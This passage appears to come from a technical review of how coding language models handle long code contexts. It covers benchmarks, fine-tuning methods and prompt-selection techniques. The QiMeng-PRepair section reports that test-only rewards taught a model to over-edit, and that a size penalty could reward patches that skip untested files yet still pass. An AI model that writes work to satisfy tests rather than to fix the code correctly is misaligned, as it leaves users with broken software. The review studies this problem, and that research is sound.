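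Scoring matters even more. Ma and colleagues reported that the best model, GPT-5, achieved 0.15 times the expert speedup, but they averaged the tasks with a harmonic mean, which very low values dominate. If an agent exactly matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum score of 0.001 on one, its average would be 498 / (497 + 1000), or 0.33. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-5's median patch reached 95% of the expert's speedup, and it beat the expert on 228 of the 498 tasks. The low average comes mostly from a few very low scores, including those for patches that failed the tests on tasks where the expert's gain was enormous.

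The newer results cover 450 tasks whose reference patches held up. On 66 of them, none of ten public submissions matched the expert. On 65 of those 66, the best patch still improved on the original code, and on 32 it used the same general kind of optimization as the expert's. Chen and colleagues infer that agents often have the right idea but don't apply it widely or carefully enough, which would be a milder form of the pandas case. They didn't repeat the function-by-function comparison behind the 68% figure, however, so it isn't known how much the newer models have improved at finding the right function.

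### Many changes to the same code

A patch can pass every test and still make later changes harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measured this by having agents build a program from scratch and then extend it repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, followed by more complex search patterns, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout its first version makes the later stages harder.

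The agents see a description of the required behaviour but not the tests. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem. This measure is harsh because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only the tests new to each stage were counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of the main features were counted.

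The more relevant result concerns the shape of the code. Orlanski and colleagues defined structural erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total function weight that comes from functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 20 × √100 = 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a weight of 4 × √25 = 20 per function, or 200 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 200/400, or 50%.

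Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The agents tended to add each new requirement as another branch in an existing function, which is the easiest local change. In one solution to the search problem, a single function grew to 117 lines, with branches for each kind of rule and each source of matches. Repetitive and padded code increased in 75.5% of runs. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects written by humans, which got worse less often as they grew. Instructions to write clean code improved the agents' initial code but didn't slow the decline.

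Published projects are a favourable sample of human work, since neglected ones attract fewer users. More complicated requirements would also complicate anybody's code. But the trend is hard to attribute to a long conversation, because each stage began in a fresh session with only the new description and the code the agent had already written.

### Changing too much

Models also make the opposite mistake of changing more code than necessary. One issue in Sphinx, a documentation tool, was a request for a notification whenever one document includes another. The developers added this by temporarily wrapping one method that the include process already calls. Jiang and colleagues describe how GPT-5 instead copied more than 100 lines from another library into Sphinx and changed them there. The copy would not have received the other library's later bug fixes.

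A short edit can also change too much. Astropy was wrongly converting low-precision decimal numbers to a higher-precision type. Claude wrote a rule that converted everything except decimal and complex numbers. That fixed the reported case but also converted true/false values, which made an existing test fail. The developers' rule converted only integers. Nashid and colleagues found much worse side effects with weaker models. Gemini CLI left an average of two more tests failing than before, and one patch by Qwen Code added 543 failures.

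In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 regressions, which are bugs that appear when a change breaks something that used to work, from Java and Python projects. When the prompt included the change that had caused the bug, GPT-4o fixed 39, about 1.6 times as many as the best set-up without it. From reading the patches, they report that this information narrowed the fixes and reduced unnecessary modifications. In the `django-11299` case, by contrast, GPT-5-mini rewrote a larger block after it received related files. Related code may not help a model limit its edits the way information about a bug's cause does.

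Their examples also show that people make myopic edits. In a Java library for running commands on remote machines, a developer changed one method so that it escaped the `%` character, which has a special meaning on Windows. A second method still had other code escape `%`, so the character was escaped twice. The change was correct on its own, but the error appeared in a method that nobody had changed. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 5,741 Linux kernel bug reports, about half of which were regressions.

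The two kinds of mistake need different fixes. Training models to make smaller edits might have prevented the Sphinx rewrite, but it wouldn't have helped any model find `ExclusionConstraint`.

### Does a long context cause it?

None of these studies varied context length while keeping the task the same. Some show that these failures can occur without a long context. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models overlooked errors in single classes, and code in SlopCodeBench got worse without any accumulated conversation, although the program grew at each stage.

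Records of agent runs show a link between length and failure. Nashid and colleagues found that failed repairs used 33% to 440% more input tokens than successful ones, depending on the agent, and Jiang and colleagues saw a sharp increase in all three of their models. The most likely explanation is that failure causes the length. An agent that hasn't found the fix keeps searching and testing, so its context would grow even if length did no harm.

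A proper test would add files to the same task in stages, as LongSWE-Bench could, but use issues that require changes in several known places. For the billing bug, the model might get the three files alone, then with 30 others, then with 300. The experimenter would run the tests and count how many necessary and unnecessary places each patch changed. If length causes myopic edits, patches that fix only invoices should become more common as files are added. If they are just as common with three files, something else is causing them.

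Sam-Bodden's repair experiment comes close to measuring this, because every issue had a fix in at least two files and the model saw each issue with more and with less of the surrounding code. But patches were scored by whether the tests passed, so missing a file counted the same as getting the logic wrong, and the shorter prompts revealed every place that needed a change. Sepidband and colleagues tried many more contexts, but most of their issues have fixes in a single file. The missed places in either experiment could be counted by comparing the saved patches with the developers' fixes, without new model runs.

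## Training models to use long code inputs

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is a possible remedy for long-context failures and also a way to test their causes. Suppose a model ignores `round_money()` in a long context, and a fine-tuned copy uses the function in the same context. Then length didn't make the failure inevitable, and the earlier training was at least partly to blame. (Other researchers train a separate model to choose or trim the context, which changes the input rather than the model that reads it.)

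A higher score after fine-tuning isn't enough to show that a model has learned to use its context, because fine-tuning can also make it better at writing code in general. One check is to test the model before and after fine-tuning, both with and without the surrounding code. If it has learned to use its context, its score with that code should rise by more than its score without it.

Researchers tried the idea on prose first. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model called FILM on questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more passages of about 128 tokens, which could be anywhere in the text. A model that relied on the beginning and end would often fail, so the training encouraged FILM to use the whole input.

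### Completing code that depends on other files

In *Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to code completion, in which a model fills a gap in a file. They suspected that models neglect other files because ordinary training mostly rewards using nearby text.

One of their examples has about 16,000 tokens of context, including a function called `_hash_naive` that scrambles a number. The models had to complete another function, which hashes a list. The developer's code called `_hash_naive(data[i])`, but aiXcoder-7B, a code completion model, wrote `data[i] * i`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made up a different formula. This is the same mistake as writing a new rounding rule instead of calling `round_money()`.

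The researchers built training data from 2,000 projects in Python, Java, C++ and Go by removing code that other files would help to predict. Some of the removed code was lines that call a function defined in another file, and the rest resembled code elsewhere in the project. Each prompt contained the code around the gap, the files that the current file imports, and the ten 20-line snippets most similar to the code just before the gap. The code from other files averaged about 12,000 tokens and sometimes exceeded 128,000. This produced 120,000 training examples and 12,000 test examples. The test examples came from projects created after March 2024, when the training data of the newest model in the study ends.

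Half of the training examples went into supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the developer's code. The other half went into direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another and needs no separate model to assign rewards. For each prompt, the partly trained model wrote ten completions, and the researchers kept up to three wrong ones. They paired each wrong completion with the developer's code, which gave 75,169 pairs. The loss for a pair is

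−log σ(β × [log(P(right) / P₀(right)) − log(P(wrong) / P₀(wrong))])

P is a completion's probability under the model in training, and P₀ is its probability under a copy saved at the start of this stage. The constant β is 0.9, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model learns to rank the developer's code above its own mistakes. For example, if training doubles the probability of the right completion and halves that of the wrong one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.25.

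The table shows the share of completions that matched the developer's code exactly. CrossCodeEval is a public benchmark of completions that depend on other files. The middle column is a control, a version of aiXcoder-7B trained in the ordinary way on the same number of extra tokens from the same projects.

| Test | aiXcoder-7B | Ordinary extra training | aiXcoder-7B-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test, Python calls to other files | 62.5% | 61.6% | 69.7% |
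| Own test, Python passages resembling other code | 48.6% | 42.9% | 58.2% |
| CrossCodeEval, Python | 31.2% | 32.3% | 40.5% |
| CrossCodeEval, Java | 42.5% | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CrossCodeEval, TypeScript | 47.0% | 47.2% | 56.0% |
| CrossCodeEval, C# | 46.3% | 47.2% | 55.9% |

The gains are large, and the control shows that extra data alone doesn't explain them. They also carried over to TypeScript and C#, which weren't in the training examples. The new model named the right function in 94.4% of Python calls, up from 83.4%. The paper's claim of more than 90% accuracy holds for Python and Java (92.4%) but not for C++ (87.7%) or Go (81.3%).

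It is less clear that the model learned to use other files better. Li and colleagues also tested it on prompts with all code from other files removed, to check that the training hadn't hurt ordinary completion. The result also provides the comparison needed to judge whether the model uses other files better.

| Average exact matches, own test | aiXcoder-7B | aiXcoder-7B-v2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
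| With code from other files | 60.4% | 68.0% | 7.6 points |
| Without it | 46.1% | 53.1% | 7.0 points |

Code from other files raised the old model's score by 14.3 points and the new model's by 14.9, so most of the new model's improvement must have come from something other than better use of that code. The new model also scored higher on HumanEval (51.8%, up from 43.2%), which consists of small problems that don't involve a larger project.

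Part of the gain may come from learning the expected form of an answer, such as where to stop, since an extra line makes an exact match fail. The results of training on only one kind of gap also suggest this. Training only on calls to other files lowered the model's average on the full test to 52.4%, below its score before training. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to slight overfitting. The preference stage raised the average only from 67.3% to 68.0%.

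### A small amount of project-level training

JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, got similar gains with far less data. In *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) extended the context window of OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. They used about a billion tokens of project data, compared with roughly 300 billion for Qwen2.5-Coder.

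OpenCoder represents a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, so attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. Sapronov and Glukhov slowed the rotation, which makes long distances look more like those the model already knows, and then trained the model with various kinds of text in front of the file to be completed. The test was to write the next line of a Python file. These are the scores on lines that use something defined elsewhere in the project:

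| Training | Current file only, up to 4,096 tokens | With nearby project files, up to 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None, original rotation | 26.4% | 0.0% |
| None, slower rotation | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Slower rotation, single files only | 25.9% | 45.2% |
| Slower rotation, random tokens before each file | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Slower rotation, least relevant project files | 25.8% | 47.9% |
| Slower rotation, nearest project files | 26.2% | 48.8% |
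| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, for comparison | 27.2% | 48.5% |

The third row is the most surprising because the model trained only on single files, yet it gained 19 points from other files in the test. The training took only 72 million tokens. When the researchers repeated it without changing the rotation, the score with 16,384 tokens stayed at zero.

The original model could already use other files when everything fitted into 4,096 tokens, and adding nearby files within that limit raised its score from 26.4% to 36.6%. But it had no way to represent longer distances. Training on real projects added at most 3.6 points to the score reached by training on single files, and it hardly mattered whether the training files were relevant. At least for one-line completions by a small model, this counts against the idea that a model must train on distant dependencies before it can use them.

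Badly chosen training examples can teach a model to rely on copying. In one experiment, each training file was preceded by copies of itself. The resulting model scored 96.7% when the test context also contained copies, but only 34.7% with ordinary project files, and its score on the current file alone fell to 19.6%. Training the model to predict the tokens of the context as well as those of the final file removed most of the harm and raised its score with project files to 46.4%.

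### Training on code from several projects

*OctoLong* is based on the opposite belief, that long training texts help only if they contain many long-range dependencies. Its program takes a Python file and fetches the code of the functions and classes it uses, even from outside packages. It repeats this for the fetched code, for up to ten rounds or 128,000 tokens. The context starts with the most remote code and ends with the original file. For `invoices.py`, the context would start with code from any outside package that `round_money()` relies on, followed by `money.py` and then `invoices.py` itself.

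To compare their data with other sources, they counted "key tokens", which are much easier to predict with the whole context than with recent text alone. A token near the end of a context is key if

log P(token | whole context) − log P(token | recent text only) > 2

A token passes the test only if the whole context makes it at least e², or about 7.4, times as likely. About 7% of tokens passed in the contexts that the program built, compared with 1.8% in ordinary single-project code and 0.9% in books. The low rates in ordinary text support the explanation that training rarely rewards the use of distant context. All these figures depend on the two models that supplied the probabilities, and a better model might find more tokens that pass.

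The researchers then extended the context length of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They trained the models on about 50 billion tokens, 12% of which came from the new program, and then on 10 billion tokens of instructions and agent records. They also trained a comparison version of the 8-billion-parameter model on an equally large mix without cross-project code.

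| Test of the 8-billion-parameter model | With cross-project code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing calls and changes in long code (LooGLE V2) | 29.9 | 26.4 |
| Questions about whole projects (LongCodeQA) | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| Finding a described function (RepoQA) | 64.8 | 61.6 |
| Finding an earlier reply in a long conversation (MRCR) | 40.9 | 36.9 |
| Using tools over many turns (τ²-Bench) | 27.4 | 22.4 |
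| Short programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| Short tasks that use libraries (BigCodeBench Hard) | 19.4 | 17.6 |

The gains were 3.0 to 3.5 points on long code and 1.2 to 1.9 points on short code, so some of the improvement is general and some seems specific to long inputs. The training code was all Python, but the model also improved on RepoQA, which covers five languages, and on conversations and tool use.

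How much of the gain came from the cross-project code is uncertain, because the two mixes differed in other ways. Books made up 30% of the comparison mix but under 10% of the new one, while academic papers rose from 4% to 19%. The researchers repeated the tests three times but trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much two identical training runs would differ.

Companies' own training can work as well as OctoLong's. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an Alibaba model that also went through reinforcement learning (training with rewards), scored 38.6 on MRCR and 30.9 on τ²-Bench. The OctoLong model of the same size scored 36.9 and 25.2.

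### Strengthening the relevant text

More training on long inputs may not help if irrelevant text keeps the model from learning what it should. Two methods are designed to change what the model attends to during training.

Context denoising training is the work of Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*. It starts by estimating how much each input token matters to the answer. The measure is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's input vector, which describes how the loss would change if that vector changed slightly. Call it gᵢ for token i, and let t be the average size of all the gradients. Each vector vᵢ then becomes

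vᵢ − lr × b × gᵢ, if the size of gᵢ is below t
vᵢ, otherwise

Here lr is the learning rate and b sets the strength of the change. Their product was 0.00005 in the main experiments. The model then trains on the altered input with the usual loss, −log P(correct answer | altered input).

If four tokens have gradients of size 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.8, the average is 1.0. The method treats the fourth token as critical and leaves it unchanged. It subtracts gradients from the vectors of the other three, which moves them in the direction that lowers the loss, so these unimportant tokens interfere less with the right answer. In a synthetic test, this alone raised attention on the critical tokens nearly tenfold.

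The code results come from LongBench-E, which scores how closely a completion matches the reference text.

| Code completion score | Before | Ordinary training on the same data | Context denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.3 | 57.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 69.3 | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-V0.3-Instruct | 47.0 | – | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.2 | – | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.5 | – | 19.2 |

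Denoising raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by eight points, but the base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, scored 69.3 without it. The benchmark allows only 64 tokens of output and penalizes extra text, and Tang and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4o lost points because its answer was too long. Denoising may therefore have restored the base model's tendency to simply continue the code, rather than improved its reading of the context. Tang and colleagues also point to 263 code completion examples in the training data, but ordinary fine-tuning used the same data and didn't improve the score.

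The method is also less suited to reducing distraction than its name suggests. In the synthetic test, Tang and colleagues counted misleading facts as critical along with the supporting ones, because both are relevant to the answer. The method weakens unrelated filler. In the billing code, the old currency converter would probably have large gradients and stay as prominent as `round_money()`.

*FocuSFT* instead addresses diluted attention during fine-tuning. According to its researchers, a model that spends most of its attention on the first few tokens learns little from the rest of a training example. Each training step therefore has an inner and an outer part. The inner part adds small temporary weights φ to the model's permanent weights θ, starting from zero, and improves them twice on the current example:

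φ ← φ − η × (gradient of L(θ, φ) with respect to φ)

The outer part then adjusts θ to reduce the same loss, L(θ, φ), using the improved φ, and discards φ. The loss L is the sum of −log P over the tokens of the response. The temporary weights φ are supposed to act as a rough memory of the example, so that θ learns from a clearer representation of it. Because φ is trained on the same response that the outer part has to predict, it can overfit, and the results got much worse with three inner steps instead of two.

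During training, FocuSFT lets context tokens also attend to later context tokens, which removes the special position of the opening ones. On one 4,096-token conversation, the first five tokens took 30.1% of the attention under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.06% under FocuSFT, while the share for the rest of the context rose from 13.5% to 41.4%. Once trained, the model again lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so these figures may not describe its behaviour in use.

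The experiments include no code benchmark. They used Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 3,000 agent conversations of at most 4,096 tokens. This is its accuracy on BABILong, which scatters simple facts through long stories:

| Fine-tuning | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
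| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely improved the model, so the method's gain didn't come only from more training data. Two-way attention, the part of the method that removes attention sinks, lowered accuracy when used alone, and most of the gain came from the temporary weights. These results therefore don't show that sinks were the main obstacle. The method took 1.71 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning but adds no overhead when the model runs.

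### Training that makes recall worse

Training can also undo a model's ability to use distant text. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hybrid models on worked reasoning, a common way to make models better at hard problems. Hybrid models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text and needs much less computation for long inputs.

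After the fine-tuning, the hybrids got much worse at finding planted facts, especially in longer contexts and harder versions of the test. HypeNet-9B fell from 67.2% to 9.4% on one version with 256,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training text, arguing that its gradients favour short-range patterns and so disturb the two matrices that each attention head uses to compute queries and keys.

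The proposed repair, QK-Restore, follows from this diagnosis. It copies the query and key matrices back from the model before fine-tuning and keeps all the other new weights, with no further training. On a different version of the test at the same length, it raised HypeNet-5B's score from 65.4% to 76.4%, and the model kept its gains in reasoning. Restoring just these matrices brought back much of the lost ability, which is good evidence that much of the damage is in them. It doesn't show that ordinary transformers lose recall in the same way, and finding a planted fact is easier than tracing a call through a project.

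*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes a milder loss in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They became worse at using information in the prompt when it was in the chat format, which marks who is speaking. The researchers link the decline to a bias toward particular speakers that the models learned in training. This would matter a great deal for a coding agent, since nearly everything it reads is in such a format.

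### Penalizing unnecessary changes

Rewards can also teach a model to edit badly. In reinforcement learning for code repair, the usual reward is 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, so a model loses nothing by rewriting code that already worked. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, measured the effect with an edit cost:

edit cost = lines inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ lines in the faulty program

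One example is a 20-line function that should round halves away from zero, but two of its lines have "up" and "down" swapped. Replacing those two lines has an edit cost of 2/20, or 0.1. A model trained only to pass tests rewrote the whole function in about ten lines, for an edit cost of roughly 0.9, and its version rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

Under the pass-or-fail reward, average edit cost rose steadily during training and eventually passed 0.6. To counter this, Ke and colleagues had the model attempt each repair several times and gave each attempt the reward

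1 − β × σ((its edit cost − average edit cost) ÷ standard deviation), if it is correct
0, if it is wrong

The average and standard deviation cover only the correct attempts, and σ is the same function as before. With β at 0.05, a correct repair of average size gets a reward of 0.975, one a standard deviation larger gets 0.963, and one a standard deviation smaller gets 0.987. These small differences matter when all the attempts are correct, because the training method compares attempts at the same bug with one another. The penalty applies only when a large enough share of the attempts succeed (80% in the main Python experiment), so that the model doesn't learn to make small wrong edits.

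To get training data without human labels, the researchers had the model insert bugs into correct programs. They then tested repairs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. In the table, a "minimal" repair is correct and changes the program no more than the reference fix does.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, first attempt | Python, correct | Python, minimal | Verilog, correct | Verilog, minimal |
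|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Asked to make minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Rewarded for small correct edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training for correctness made the model better at repairing code but much more prone to unnecessary edits, especially on Verilog. This is clear evidence that models can learn to over-edit. Adding the penalty fixed the problem with almost no loss of correctness, although a smaller model lost 1.5 points on Python. Asking for minimal changes helped far less. The Verilog results are somewhat inflated because models planted the bugs in both the training and test data, using code from the same collection. People introduced the bugs in the Python test by hand.

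These repairs were all to single functions. In a whole project, a penalty on size could favor a shortsighted edit. Suppose a correct patch has to update `round_money()` and the calls to it in both `invoices.py` and `refunds.py`, but the tests cover only invoices. A patch that skips `refunds.py` would pass and earn a higher reward because it is smaller. The safety of the penalty therefore depends on how well the tests cover the required changes. Ke and colleagues expect the method to work for whole files and projects, because models usually write patches at that scale, but they leave that to future work.

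### What carries over, and to which models

The completion training also helped with two programming languages it hadn't included, and the edit penalty still reduced unnecessary changes when Ke and colleagues trained on Python and tested on Verilog, or the reverse.

The effect of input length is harder to reduce through training. FocuSFT improved accuracy on inputs up to eight times as long as its training examples, but the trained model still lost accuracy as inputs grew. Its accuracy on BABILong fell by 41.6 points from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 37.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped 17.0 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens before context denoising training and 18.4 points after it. Both methods raised scores at nearly every length but did not reduce the decline. This suggests that the models' earlier training had caused some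 of their errors, but gives little reason to think it had caused the length effect.

These experiments used models with no more than 14 billion parameters and training examples no longer than about 128,000 tokens. Larger commercial models may have less to gain because they have already had much of this practice. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on trillions of tokens, in sequences of up to 262,144. Besides predicting the next token, the model had to fill gaps in the middle of long documents, much as in the completion training. The developers also did not train it to predict highly repetitive text, such as near-identical file headers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they do the same.

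It is also unclear whether the gains survive the long reinforcement learning that turns a model into a coding agent. OctoLong didn't test this, and later training can almost completely wipe out recall, as it did in the hybrid models.

No one measured whether training makes a model better at finding every place that needs a change, either. Li and colleagues come closest, because their model needs code from other files to fill the gaps it is given. But each gap marks exactly where to write, while the hard part of the billing bug is noticing that `refunds.py` needs attention.

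## Choosing which code to put in the prompt

The other remedy is to give the model less to read, so a program has to choose the code. For a single prompt with a fixed token budget, it can do this in three ways. It can split the repository into pieces and add those most similar to the issue until the budget is full, which is called retrieval. It can start with too much code and delete the parts that look least useful. Or it can pick a few files and include them whole.

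Each method could fail on the billing bug. The complaint is about invoices, so retrieval might fill the prompt with `invoices.py` and its tests and leave out `money.py`. Deletion might keep `money.py` but remove half of the faulty line. Picking files leaves every line intact, but the prompt contains nothing from files the program didn't pick.

### Narrowing in steps

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses GPT-4o to narrow a project down from files to functions to lines. The model first reads the issue and a tree of folder and file names, then lists suspicious files. The program combines this list with the results of a text-similarity search and keeps three files. The model sees only the headers of their classes and functions, picks the ones worth reading, then reads those in full and chooses the places to edit. The repair prompt contains these places with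 ten lines on either side. The program generates 40 patches per issue and chooses one by running tests and taking a majority vote.

Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%. That was more than any open-source agent at the time, although the best commercial tool reached 43%. When the model chose files from their names alone, its list included the ones the developers changed on 78.7% of issues, compared with 67.7% for the similarity search. The model may have done well partly because it remembered well-known projects from its training data.

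Code completion is an easier case because the location of the new code is already known. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Context Pruning*, kept the whole current file and the functions and classes of the files it imports. From the rest of the project, they kept the five functions most similar to the code around the insertion point and only the headers of some others. This shortened the input from over 50,000 tokens to about 8,000, and CodeGemma-7B's exact-match rate rose from 36.7% to 41.2%.

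The comparison favors the method because CodeGemma could read only about 8,000 tokens, so the "whole repository" was really a random arrangement of files, cut to fit. The result shows that chosen code beats random code of about the same length. The smallest model, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, did better with just the current file (16.7%) than with the pruned project (12.9%).

### Ranking functions against an issue

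Some retrieval programs use a keyword search such as BM25. Others use dense retrieval, in which a model turns the issue and each piece of code into vectors and the program compares them. Either can miss the faulty code, because bug reports describe symptoms.

Reddy, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SweRank*, trained a retriever on past fixes to deal with this. They collected resolved issues from 3,387 Python projects and paired each issue with a function that the developers had changed. As wrong answers, they used 15 functions from the same project that resembled the issue but stayed the same. If h is the vector for the issue, h⁺ the vector for the changed function and hₖ the vectors of all the functions in a training batch, the loss is

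−log( e^(h·h⁺) / Σ e^(h·hₖ) )

Training uses the softmax from the attention formula, so it raises the score of the changed function relative to the others. A second, larger model then takes the issue and the best candidates together as input and reorders the candidates.

The larger version of SweRank put every function that needed changing in its top ten for 88.7% of 274 issues. LocAgent, an agent running on Claude 3.5, did so for 77.4%, and BM25 did so for 36.9%. Reordering cost about 1.5 cents per issue, compared with 66 cents for the agent. *SweRank+* (2025) extends the approach to several programming languages and to multi-turn searches.

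The researchers trained SweRank's retriever only on examples in which an existing model ranked the changed function among the 20 most similar to the issue. Without this filter, training made the retriever worse. But the filter also removes examples in which the changed code looks least like the issue, possibly including the invoice bug. SweRank still beat LocAgent, 65.2% to 60.9%, on the issues that shared the fewest words with the code to change.

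Better ranking led to a much smaller gain in repair. The repair program SWE-Fixer resolved 21.0% of issues with its own file finder, 24.5% with SweRank and 25.9% when Reddy and colleagues supplied the correct file. The gain from SweRank is about ten issues, little more than a rerun could produce. Most of the remaining failures came from the model that wrote the patches.

### Deleting what scores low

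The LLMLingua compressors were designed for prose. LLMLingua-2 uses a small classifier, trained on meeting transcripts, to estimate whether each token is worth keeping. LongLLMLingua first ranks whole passages by how well a model can predict the question after reading them, then deletes tokens within the best ones. Both can damage code. In one file, LLMLingua-2 turned the first of these lines into the second:

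```python
from typing import Any, cast, Dict, Literal, Optional
from typing import Any, cast Dict Literal Optional
```

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeZip*, delete larger units instead. Their score is based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The score of a piece of code c for an instruction q is

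score(c) = perplexity(q) − perplexity(q after reading c)

Suppose the instruction to fix the invoice total has a perplexity of 20 on its own, 16 after the model reads `round_money()` and 18 after it reads the old currency converter. Each function's score is the drop in perplexity, so `round_money()` scores 4 and the converter scores 2. The program keeps the highest-scoring functions and replaces the others with a placeholder. It then splits the functions it kept into blocks, starting a new block wherever a line is much harder to predict than its neighbours. Functions with higher scores get a larger share of the budget, and within each function the program finds the set of blocks with the highest total score that fits its share.

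One method ranks functions by how much they make the instruction easier to predict. It can find code that shares no words with the task, such as a `Config` class that a training function relies on. Ranking functions by text similarity instead lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's exact completions from 32.4% to 25.2%. But a function can make the instruction easier to predict without being needed for the answer.

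In tests, LongCodeZip cut contexts of roughly 9,000 to 12,000 tokens to about a fifth or a quarter of their length. In the RepoQA benchmark, the model has to find a function from its description and copy it out.

| Test and model | Full context | LongCodeZip | LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 12.2% |
| Completion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.2% | 40.2% | 16.2% |
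| RepoQA, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 38.3% | 75.3% | 1.5% |
| RepoQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.7% | 88.9% | 3.0% |

Claude scored about the same when most of the context was removed. The older DeepSeek model's score nearly doubled, so irrelevant code, or just the length of the context, had been hurting it badly. LLMLingua-2's scores on RepoQA are close to zero because the model can't copy a function exactly from a damaged version of it.

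### Picking a few whole files

In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang and colleagues propose a selector that asks the model itself which files it needs. It works like this:

1. The program lists the file paths that share the most words with the issue. The list contains at most half of the project's paths by length, and never more than 16,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the issue and the list and names the files that must change. It does this twice, without seeing its first answer.
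3. The program keeps the files that both answers name, apart from tests and documentation. If none remain, it uses a third answer.
4. The model reads the issue and the chosen files and may ask for up to four searches, for example for a function's definition or its callers.
5. The program runs the searches and takes the function around each match, or a few lines if there isn't one, from at most eight other files.
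6. The prompt contains the chosen files in full, followed by these extracts.

With GPT-5.6, the prompt contained an average of 1.7 whole files and extracts from six others. For the billing bug, both answers might name only `invoices.py`, but the model could still request the definition of `round_money()`, which would add the faulty function to the prompt.

### Equal budgets on 300 issues

Yang and colleagues compared the three approaches on 300 issues from 2025 and 2026, each from a different Python project. For each issue, the selector built its prompt first. The other methods then had to use the same number of tokens, an average of 13,800 for GPT-5.6 and 27,100 for Claude Opus 5. The model wrote one patch without tools, and the researchers ran the project's tests to check whether it worked.

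They describe each prompt with two measures:

gold-file recall = gold files that appear in the prompt ÷ all gold files
verbatim share = prompt lines that match a line in their source file ÷ all prompt lines

The second measure ignores blank lines. The first is generous because it counts a file even if only a small part of it is in the prompt. If the billing fix changes `money.py` and `refunds.py`, a prompt with three lines of `money.py` and none of `refunds.py` has a recall of 50%, even if those three lines are the wrong ones.

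The first three columns of numbers in the table are for GPT-5.6. A patch "applies" if the lines it quotes match the real file closely enough for a program to make the change. SWE-Pruner is a program trained to remove lines for coding agents.

| What filled the prompt | Gold-file recall | Verbatim share | Patches that apply | Resolved, GPT-5.6 | Resolved, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 79.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
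| LongCodeZip | 72.2% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| LongLLMLingua | 63.7% | 67.1% | 84.0% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 78.3% | 17.5% | 70.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| SWE-Pruner | 77.4% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| BM25, whole files | 49.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
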